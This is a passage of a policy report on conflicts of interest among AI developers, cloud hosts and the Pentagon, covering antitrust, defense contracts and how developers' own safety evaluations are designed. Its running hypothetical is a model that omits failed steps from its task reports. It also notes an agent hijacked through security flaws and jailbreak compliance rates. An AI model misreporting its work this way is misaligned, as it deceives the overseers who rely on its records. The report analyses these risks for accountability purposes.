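Digital Trends, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023. If these reports are right, the developer was more cautious than the host both times. As well as reselling the model, Microsoft was building it into its own search engine, where it hoped to take users from Google.

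The episode also shows how little a joint board can do if one partner ignores it. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computers, which may have made it reluctant to object loudly. OpenAI's directors were not properly informed. One of them, Tasha McCauley, reportedly heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. When Microsoft cited the GPT-4 review to the British government a year later, readers had no way of knowing about the test in India.

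### Refusing a rival, for safety or for profit

Besides criticizing a competitor's model, a host can refuse to list the model or to rent computers to its developer. Competition economists call this foreclosure when it denies a rival something the rival needs. The host can also raise the rival's costs without refusing outright, for example through higher prices, slow service or a long safety review that delays each release.

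Suppose Firm A earns $20 million a month from reselling a rival's model and would earn $60 million if all those customers switched to its own. Dropping the rival's model would be profitable if more than a third of them switched. If Firm A also owned part of the rival, and dropping the model cost it another $10 million a month through those shares, more than half would have to switch. Giving the model a harsh safety verdict is less risky than dropping it, because Firm A can keep selling it to customers who aren't put off by the verdict.

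A biased verdict is less profitable for Firm A if customers can buy the rival's model from another host. One host therefore can't do much harm to a developer whose models are on every large cloud platform, but it could do far more to a small developer with only one cloud provider.

US law gives limited help to a rival that a cloud host refuses to serve. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of AI partnerships and discloses owning Microsoft stock, describes two Supreme Court cases. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the court held that a monopolist could be liable for ending a profitable arrangement with a competitor to drive it out of the market. In *Trinko* (2004), it took a much narrower view, and a rival now has to show that the refusal sacrificed profits and made sense only as a way to harm competitors. A plausible safety concern would make that very hard to prove, whether or not it was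 the real motive. These cases also apply only to firms with monopoly power.

Microsoft held Grok 4 back for about two months in 2025, probably because of safety concerns rather than favoritism toward OpenAI. It usually offered OpenAI's new models on the day of their release, but it had also been quick to list Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1, which competed with OpenAI. It slowed down just after a public scandal and bad test results, and it later let Grok 4 into the catalog. Microsoft applied a content filter to both Grok 4 and GPT-5, so the filter in itself is not a sign of favoritism.

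The same questions would help in other cases. Did the host run the same tests on its own model? Did it accept a repair, or keep finding new objections? A host with a real safety concern should also be willing to let someone else check its results.

A company can refuse to do business with a rival and still let it run safety tests. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

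### Can a lab criticize its landlord?

A developer that rents computers from a competitor might hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic now rents from SpaceX, which owns xAI. In July 2025, before that deal, Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks publicly called xAI "reckless" for launching Grok 4 without documenting its safety tests. We don't know whether an Anthropic employee would be as outspoken today.

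Anthropic has some reason to be careful. SpaceX could end the contract or take back capacity, and Jing points out that it could also offer worse service or change its prices at a critical moment. This leverage could affect Anthropic's behavior even if SpaceX never used it. SpaceX may also learn when Anthropic does its training runs and what research it prioritizes, which would interest the developers of Grok.

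But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. Once all the capacity is in place, Anthropic's payments should come to about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than SpaceX's whole AI segment earned in the third quarter of 2026. Jing raises the possibility that SpaceX might compete less hard with such a valuable customer. The same dependence could make SpaceX reluctant to publicize a fault in Claude. In that case each company would have a reason to hold back criticism of the other, and the public would lose two informed critics.

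A cloud customer has less reason to risk its computing supply over a safety warning about its host's model than over a business dispute, because the warning mostly benefits other people. Business partners do come into open conflict over money and control, where they have a lot to gain. OpenAI threatened Microsoft with antitrust action over its cloud spending commitments while it was still a major customer, according to Jing. Microsoft sold Grok even though Elon Musk had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

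It helps to know who supplies a lab's computers before drawing conclusions from what the lab says about a competitor's safety. If a lab criticizes its own cloud host, the criticism is probably sincere, because making it is risky. Silence could mean approval, caution or lack of interest. A lab with several hosts risks less by being candid about any one of them.

### Where the competition inquiries stand

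Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have examined the links between cloud hosts and AI developers, but none has made safety a central question.

In the United States, the FTC's January 2025 staff report raised concerns about the partnerships without accusing anyone of breaking the law. By August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered the report's significance uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI dominance appeared to be changing the FTC's priorities (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). The FTC has also been investigating Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was still demanding information from Microsoft's competitors.

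Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in 2024 and 2025 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, or Microsoft's with OpenAI, as mergers. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In July 2025 a separate CMA inquiry concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status," which would let the CMA set rules for their conduct.

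The European Commission also decided not to treat Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the most powerful platforms. It aimed to finish in about 12 months. Both the British and European cloud cases were due to move forward in 2026, so either position may have changed since.

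The legal tests help explain why safety gets so little attention. A merger authority asks whether a deal will reduce competition, usually by looking at effects on price, quality, choice and innovation. Safety can count as part of quality if customers value it, but harm to bystanders doesn't fit easily. The CMA came closer to addressing safety in its 2024 principles for AI models, which say that consumers and businesses should have the right information about a model's risks and limitations. A blunt warning like the one about Grok serves that aim, but the principles do not oblige a host to publish one.

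The Digital Markets Act limits the use of safety as an excuse for exclusion on phones and computers. A gatekeeper must let other companies' apps onto its operating system, but it can take strictly necessary, proportionate and justified measures to protect the system. A similar rule for cloud hosts would let them keep out a dangerous model but require them to explain why a lesser measure, such as a filter, would not be enough.

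### Could competition law make AI less safe?

Some people worry that stronger competition enforcement would make AI more dangerous. If authorities create more independent developers, or help weaker ones catch up, each developer has less time to spend on safety before a rival overtakes it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners affects a team's speed more than skill does. Giving the teams more information about each other's progress can also increase it. If that is right, a host that passes what it learns about a tenant to its own developers could make the race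 more dangerous as well as less fair.

Competition law can also stop rivals from slowing down together. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, they would be restricting supply, as cartels do. The US Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in a somewhat similar case in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The court held that a group can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A short pause to fix a specific danger might fare better than a permanent ban on price competition, but the legal risk could still discourage companies from discussing a pause. This matters because several developers have made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do.

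A duty to deal with rivals could weaken another check, the host's freedom to refuse a model. Microsoft was able to delay Grok 4 because it had that freedom. A host that had to serve every developer on equal terms, with no exception for safety, would lose it.

There are good reasons to doubt that less competition would make AI safer. A few large firms can race each other just as hard as many small ones, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already do. In Tsoy's model, competition between deployers made their products safer. Customers also need an alternative to abandon an unsafe model.

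Enforcement might even slow the race. Investments and discounted computing from the largest hosts helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow quickly. If authorities had blocked those partnerships, there might now be fewer frontier developers, or the existing ones might be less advanced. The effect on safety therefore depends on the remedy. Forcing hosts to give more developers cheap computing would probably speed up the race, while limiting how much a host can invest in its tenants could slow it.

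Competition law allows some cooperation. In 2014 the FTC and the US Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if companies did it properly. Developers can make a similar case for sharing a newly found model fault, provided they leave out prices and release plans. If a pause is needed, a government can order one by law, so companies don't have to agree on it among themselves.

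## Can safety claims made under a defense contract be trusted?

Most businesses that buy an AI model have to take the seller's word for how safe it is. The US military can write its own requirements into a contract and test each model before using it, so a contractor's safety claims to the military ought to be more reliable than those in a cloud catalog. But a military customer also puts pressures on a developer that other customers don't, and outsiders see very little of their dealings.

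### What a military buyer changes

Secrecy is the most obvious difference. If Firm A's model doesn't report a failed step while working on a classified network, security rules may stop the people who notice from warning Firm A's other customers, even those who use nearly the same model. An outside evaluator without a clearance can't examine the case.

Deadlines matter too, because Firm A loses a $40 million payment if it delivers late. The military may also want a model that refuses fewer requests. Developers train their models to decline dangerous tasks, but an officer planning an attack has legitimate reasons to ask for things that a member of the public does not.

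Once the military has built a model into its operations, it can't easily drop the supplier. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports that the military struggled to remove Anthropic's Claude from critical systems after banning it. Toh and Mullins also argue that the military has limited ability to oversee the models and the data they use because it mostly rents its AI. A customer this dependent can't credibly threaten to leave over a fault, and the officials who chose the model may not be eager to hear about one.

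The military has more reason than most customers to want accurate safety claims, since its own people may die if a model fails. It also buys repeatedly, so a contractor that misleads it risks losing future contracts.

### What the released contracts contain

The best public evidence about the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI is the more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept published in September 2026. Biddle reported that each company agreed, for up to $200 million, to build prototypes of AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting."

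All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision under which the company and the Pentagon exchange data. This could improve safety, because a developer that learns how its model fails in military use can train the next one to do better. The documents also show that the companies' engineers help shape how the military uses AI. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon. People who work that closely with a customer probably hear about faults early, but they may also come to share the customer's sense of urgency.

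The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting" exercises, in which they predict dangers that future models might pose. According to the contract wording Biddle quotes, frontier developers are good at this and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called that claim dubious. Developers know more about their next models than anyone else, but they also hope to sell those models to the customer they are advising.

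Another document, an updated OpenAI contract numbered P00003, contains a clause calling for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies agreeing to this. A company spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is labeled a draft. In a separate document dated February 6, 2026, both sides agreed to an expanded version of P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

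The public evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted the clause at some point and that its lawyer could not immediately tell which text was in force, but it doesn't settle which account is right.

A customer can ask for fewer refusals without asking for a less safe model, since unnecessary refusals are also a fault. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. But if a contract rewards low refusal rates, the developer loses money by adding a safeguard that sometimes blocks legitimate work.

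Military versions can also differ from the models that the public tests. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Gov, the version for national security users. The commercial Claude has a monitoring system that can step in when it detects harmful activity. Claude Gov's monitoring system only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. A good safety result for the commercial model is therefore only partial evidence about the military one.

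Before each new Claude model went into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those evaluations. Such testing is more trustworthy than a developer's own word, but it would be a weaker check on an integrated firm. If Google supplied Gemini on its own cloud, the cloud provider testing the model would also be its developer.

The Pentagon said little about testing when it announced the 2025 awards. DefenseScoop quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, as calling the announcement's vague reference to "risk management practices" a missed opportunity. Shanahan wanted the Pentagon to commit plainly to working with the four companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the Pentagon their model weights.

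### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 began with a disagreement over what Claude could do safely. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

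In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not safe for either purpose, judging by how Anthropic had trained and tested it. Anthropic believed Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

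The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. In a March 2 memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits.

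The memo also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this was reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also told every company that does business with the military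 to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced deals to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. Martin (2026) counted seven companies in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The list in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and includes all four integrated firms on this report's map. The agreements allow "lawful operational use," but their full terms are not public.

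Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
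| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for criticizing the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Latest known position | Still in effect in late September | In effect; request for a rehearing pending in November |

The California district court found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but said it could not trust Anthropic. The judge doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

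The appeals court took a broader view of the risk. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

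On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

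### What other suppliers might conclude

The appeals court found that Anthropic lost its place as a supplier because it insisted on a contract term. Strictly speaking, the ruling did not allow the Pentagon to punish a supplier for reporting a fault. A supplier could still tell the Pentagon that its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and let the Pentagon decide.

There is a reasonable case for dividing responsibility that way. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier with the power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Military planners need to know that a tool will be available when they need it. A contractor could also misuse safety restrictions to gain bargaining power, much as a cloud host could use a safety review to hold back a rival.

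But suppliers may well learn a broader lesson, because Michael's memo about supply chain risk counted Anthropic's public statements against it, along with one executive's question about an operation. A developer has to ask such questions to find out whether its model is failing, but a cautious executive will ask fewer of them if they can end up in such a memo.

Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, says the ruling has left contractors unsure what counts as a risk (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). Some lawyers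 have suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

Integrated firms have more to lose from such a designation. Hegseth's order to military contractors would have applied to Anthropic's cloud hosts, but the California court held that he had no power to give it. A similar order against an integrated firm could threaten its cloud business as well as its models. The Pentagon would, however, find an integrated firm much harder to exclude. SpaceX launches most of its satellites, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon run much of its cloud. A firm that the Pentagon can't replace could risk being more candid than Anthropic.

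Anthropic's rivals may have shared some of its worries. In February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that executives at OpenAI and Google had some concerns about how the military might use their models. It also raised the problem of checking that the Pentagon keeps to the terms it accepts.

### Faults that the developer can't see

Anthropic can see very little of what Claude does for the military and can't read the Pentagon's prompts, so it may never hear about a fault that needs repair. If it did learn of one, it would have to train a replacement model and wait for the military to test it.

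The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how serious this could be. Newsweek reported that it killed about 120 children during the war that began in February 2026. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

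In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Only the military and perhaps Palantir have the records that would settle the question. If Claude did, for example, summarize an old record as if it were current, Anthropic could not have found that out from its own data, and the same weakness might remain in the version it sells to hospitals and banks.

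When a contractor says it knows of no serious failures in military use, the value of that claim depends on what the contractor could observe. The information sharing provisions might give developers some of the missing evidence, but the Pentagon would still decide what to release. An integrated firm that also ran the classified cloud would have the logs on its own machines, though its contract might bar its model developers from reading them.

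### Organizational conflicts of interest

US procurement officials have long worried about contractors whose other business could bias their work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on complaints from losing bidders, divides these organizational conflicts of interest into three kinds.

| Conflict | What goes wrong | How it could happen at Firm A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased ground rules | A contractor helps set the requirements for a contract it later competes for | Firm A advises the Pentagon on testing AI models and recommends tests that its own model passes |
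| Unequal access to information | Nonpublic information from one contract helps a contractor win another | Firm A's cloud staff see how a competitor's model performs on military work |
| Impaired objectivity | A contractor has to judge its own products or those of a competitor | The Pentagon pays Firm A to evaluate several models, including its own |

A firm with more roles has more chances to get into each of these situations. Firewalls, rules that stop information from passing between parts of a firm, can help with unequal access to information. GAO has held that firewalls do little about impaired objectivity, because the whole firm still gains from a favorable judgment however well it separates its staff.

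The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing, has long required contracting officers to identify significant conflicts of interest early and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate them. It also barred them from hiring a company to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards. Congress ordered an update in 2022, and regulators proposed one in January 2025. A few months later the Trump administration began rewriting the whole regulation. Agencies have been using the new, shorter text through temporary deviations, pending formal rulemaking. It keeps the basic duty to address conflicts but gives less detailed guidance, so more depends on each contracting officer's judgment.

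The conflict-of-interest rules mostly don't cover a firm that tests a model it sells. When Google tests Gemini and gives the Pentagon the results, it is vouching for its own product, as any manufacturer does. The rules would apply if the Pentagon hired Google to evaluate models on the government's behalf. This distinction makes less sense for AI models than for trucks. The army can drive and inspect a truck itself, but a model's developer may be the only organization that has run the most revealing tests.

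The 2025 awards are "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract for prototypes that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The standard conflict-of-interest rules therefore don't automatically cover the risk forecasting service, even though it looks like a clear case of impaired objectivity. The Pentagon could have written its own protections into the agreements, but the redactions make it hard to tell whether it did.

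### When silence becomes expensive

Defense contractors have reporting duties beyond the general AI incident laws. A standard clause in military contracts gives a contractor 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected defense information. Another clause requires many federal contractors to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes, or of false claims, in connection with the contract. A company that knowingly fails to disclose such evidence can lose the right to bid for government work. Firm A's finding is neither a break-in nor a fraud, so these clauses would probably not cover it. Like the conflict rules, the clauses apply to a prototype agreement only if the parties include them.

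The False Claims Act applies much more widely. It makes a company liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

Suppose Firm A's contract requires the model to keep accurate records of its work. Firm A knows that the model sometimes omits failed steps, but delivers it anyway and collects the $40 million. If the government lost the full value of the payment, Firm A could owe $120 million. At the 25% chance of exposure used earlier, this raises the expected cost of releasing the model unrepaired by $30 million to $280 million, the same as the cost of a quiet repair. If the false claims covered a whole $200 million contract, they would raise the expected cost to $400 million, much more than the cost of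 the repair.

But the Act would do little to make Firm A report the fault. If the firm quietly repaired the model and delivered it late, it would have made no false claim, and it would keep the $50 million in customer business that it would lose by reporting. The Act mainly punishes contractors for taking money for a faulty product, so it encourages them to fix faults more than to report them.

In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had sold video surveillance software to federal and state agencies for years after learning of a serious security flaw. The case began with James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco partner in Denmark and had reported the flaw in 2008. Cisco said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million over claims, which it denied, that it had sold the government systems whose software had security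 weaknesses. These sums are tiny next to the revenue of an integrated firm, though a case over a large AI contract could cost far more.

A whistleblower who brings a successful case under the False Claims Act usually receives 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. The Act also protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation, so it covers some of the outside testers that California's AI law leaves out. This should make false safety claims more likely to be exposed. But in 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that private whistleblowers can't constitutionally bring these cases for the government, so their ability to sue may not last everywhere.

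Two other limits matter for military AI. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. A contractor has a strong defense if officials knew about a fault and paid anyway, so it has an incentive to tell at least its government customer and to keep a record of having done so. Secrecy can also end a case. In the 1990s Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the defense company TRW, alleged that the company had faked tests of software meant to tell enemy warheads from decoys. TRW denied it. The government eventually invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court, and the judge dismissed the case.

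### The record in cloud security

AI contracts are too new to have much of a record, but the government has bought cloud services from some of the same firms for well over a decade. Microsoft's history is the best documented.

In June 2024 the news organization ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist, said he had found a serious weakness in a Microsoft login product in 2016. An attacker who had already broken into a customer's own server could use it to forge credentials and reach the customer's data in the cloud, leaving little trace. Harris wanted Microsoft to warn customers and advise them to turn off a convenient sign-on feature until the weakness was properly fixed. According to Harris, a product manager objected that this could alarm the federal government while Microsoft was pursuing an enormous Pentagon cloud contract.

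Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. A few months later, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had broken into several US agencies in the SolarWinds attack and had used this weakness to access some of the data.

Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was its highest priority, and that its assessment of the issue had been reviewed several times and matched the industry consensus. Its security staff had originally reasoned, correctly, that an attacker would first need control of the customer's server. Outside researchers also made the technique public in 2017. But if Harris is right about the product manager, the hope of winning a defense contract made a fix less likely.

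The government's findings about a later attack are better supported, because they don't rest mainly on one former employee's account. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

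The board also criticized what Microsoft had told the public. In a September 2023 post, the company gave a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It later realized it had no evidence for part of that explanation, and told the board in November that the post was inaccurate. But it didn't correct the post until March 2024, about four months later, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

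The State Department had discovered the attack through detailed activity logs, which Microsoft at the time sold only to customers on a more expensive plan. Agencies without the logs were much less likely to notice it. Microsoft later made more logs available at no extra charge. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. By then Microsoft had begun a large program to improve its security. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the next such failure may not get an equally thorough public review.

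A cloud service normally goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before the government uses it. Independent assessors check the service's security and write a report for government reviewers, but the cloud company chooses and pays the assessor. This arrangement, known as auditee pays, is also normal for company auditors and credit rating agencies. Assessors need accreditation and can lose it, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they also need cloud companies to hire them again.

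An assessor depends partly on what the company discloses, and an accurate disclosure can still omit something important. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by US "digital escorts" who often lacked the skill to follow what the engineers were doing. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, and it stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon, which mentioned escorted access but not that any of the engineers were in China.

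FedRAMP approval also provides little evidence of how an AI model behaves. Claude received authorization at a high level in June 2025, which meant the service met strict standards for protecting government data, but this didn't establish that Claude would report its own mistakes.

### When the buyer is also the tester

The government has its own evaluator, which doesn't depend on developers for income. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements that allow it to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, which added three of the four integrated firms.

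This kind of testing has already led to repairs. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a way to hijack the agent, the staff could take control of its computer session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, and it described them publicly that September. A government tester can also use classified knowledge of weapons or hacking that a commercial evaluator doesn't have.

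CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary, and it can't order a developer to delay a model. The government that employs CAISI's testers also buys the models, depends on some of them, and wants American companies to lead the world in AI. Officials could be reluctant to publish a bad result about a model the military already uses. After the government's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might also hesitate to show one agency a weakness that another could hold against it. CAISI is outside the Pentagon, which offers some protection against both problems, but the president's order against Anthropic covered every federal agency.

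CAISI has been frank about foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for a group of American models. The comparison may well be fair, but a procurement officer choosing between Gemini, Grok and GPT needs results from the same test for each one.

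## Can the firm's own evaluations be trusted?

Government testers examine only some models, so the main evidence about most models is the developer's report on its own tests, often called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, states that three new models reached the company's "High" level of capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Readers can usually assume that the results are not invented, but it is much harder to tell how much they depend on choices the testers made.

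### Six choices that shape a result

Firm A could truthfully write in its safety report that it found no significant problem with the accuracy of the model's task summaries without fixing any inaccuracies, because the finding depends on how it designs the tests. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic wrote that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom," as VentureBeat reported. At least six kinds of design choice can affect the finding.

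Firm A chooses which risks to test. It might test thoroughly whether a model helps with weapons but never check a summary against a log. Such gaps can arise without any commercial motive, because people test for the failures they can imagine. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, point out that in-house testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may spot a manipulative prompt that a child would take for ordinary conversation. A reader can compare the risks listed in the firm's evaluation report with those in its safety framework, its previous report and its competitors' reports, and ask about anything missing.

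Testers also choose how hard to try. If a model breaks into a practice computer in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't. Ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts have a 92% chance. Giving the model better tools and instructions, which testers call elicitation, also raises the score. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and said that more elicitation would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A useful report gives the number of attempts, the tools, the time spent, and whether the testers used a version trained not to refuse.

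It also matters which version of the model was tested. A developer saves many versions during training, known as checkpoints, and may test one that differs from the model it sells. It may also test with a content filter on, even though some customers can turn it off. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. The evaluation report should state which version was tested, which safeguards were on, and whether staff were already using the model.

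Firms use thresholds to turn measurements into decisions, and careful people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with access to a private version and a good deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can check whether the firm set its threshold before the test and whether the threshold's wording has changed since the last model.

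Testers can also get a favorable result by choosing when to stop. If Firm A's model omits a failed step in 2% of long tasks, a tester who checks 50 tasks has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 200 tasks, that chance is under 2%. As a rough rule, finding no faults in *n* independent tasks is consistent with a true fault rate as high as 3/*n*, which is 6% for 50 tasks. Testers can also retest after a repair until the model passes. If the repair does nothing but the model passes by luck one time in five, a team that retests up to five times and stops at the first pass has a 67% chance of getting one. The number of runs, including the failed ones, is therefore as important as the result.

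Finally, the firm chooses what to publish. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers on how fully they described the context of their tests, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what they tested but only 0.35 on the access and resources the testers had. They averaged 0.15 on how the testers were chosen and paid; three reports gave a little information and the other 17 gave none. Disclosure varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, and cover reports only up to early 2025.

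A missing detail may only mean that someone wanted a shorter report, so it is worth asking the firm for it directly.

### Why in-house testing is still worth having

In-house testers have advantages that outsiders can't easily match. They can test a model throughout training, search old logs, and ask the person who wrote the training data what the model has seen. For example, when Anthropic searched for past test break-ins, it found three within about a day.

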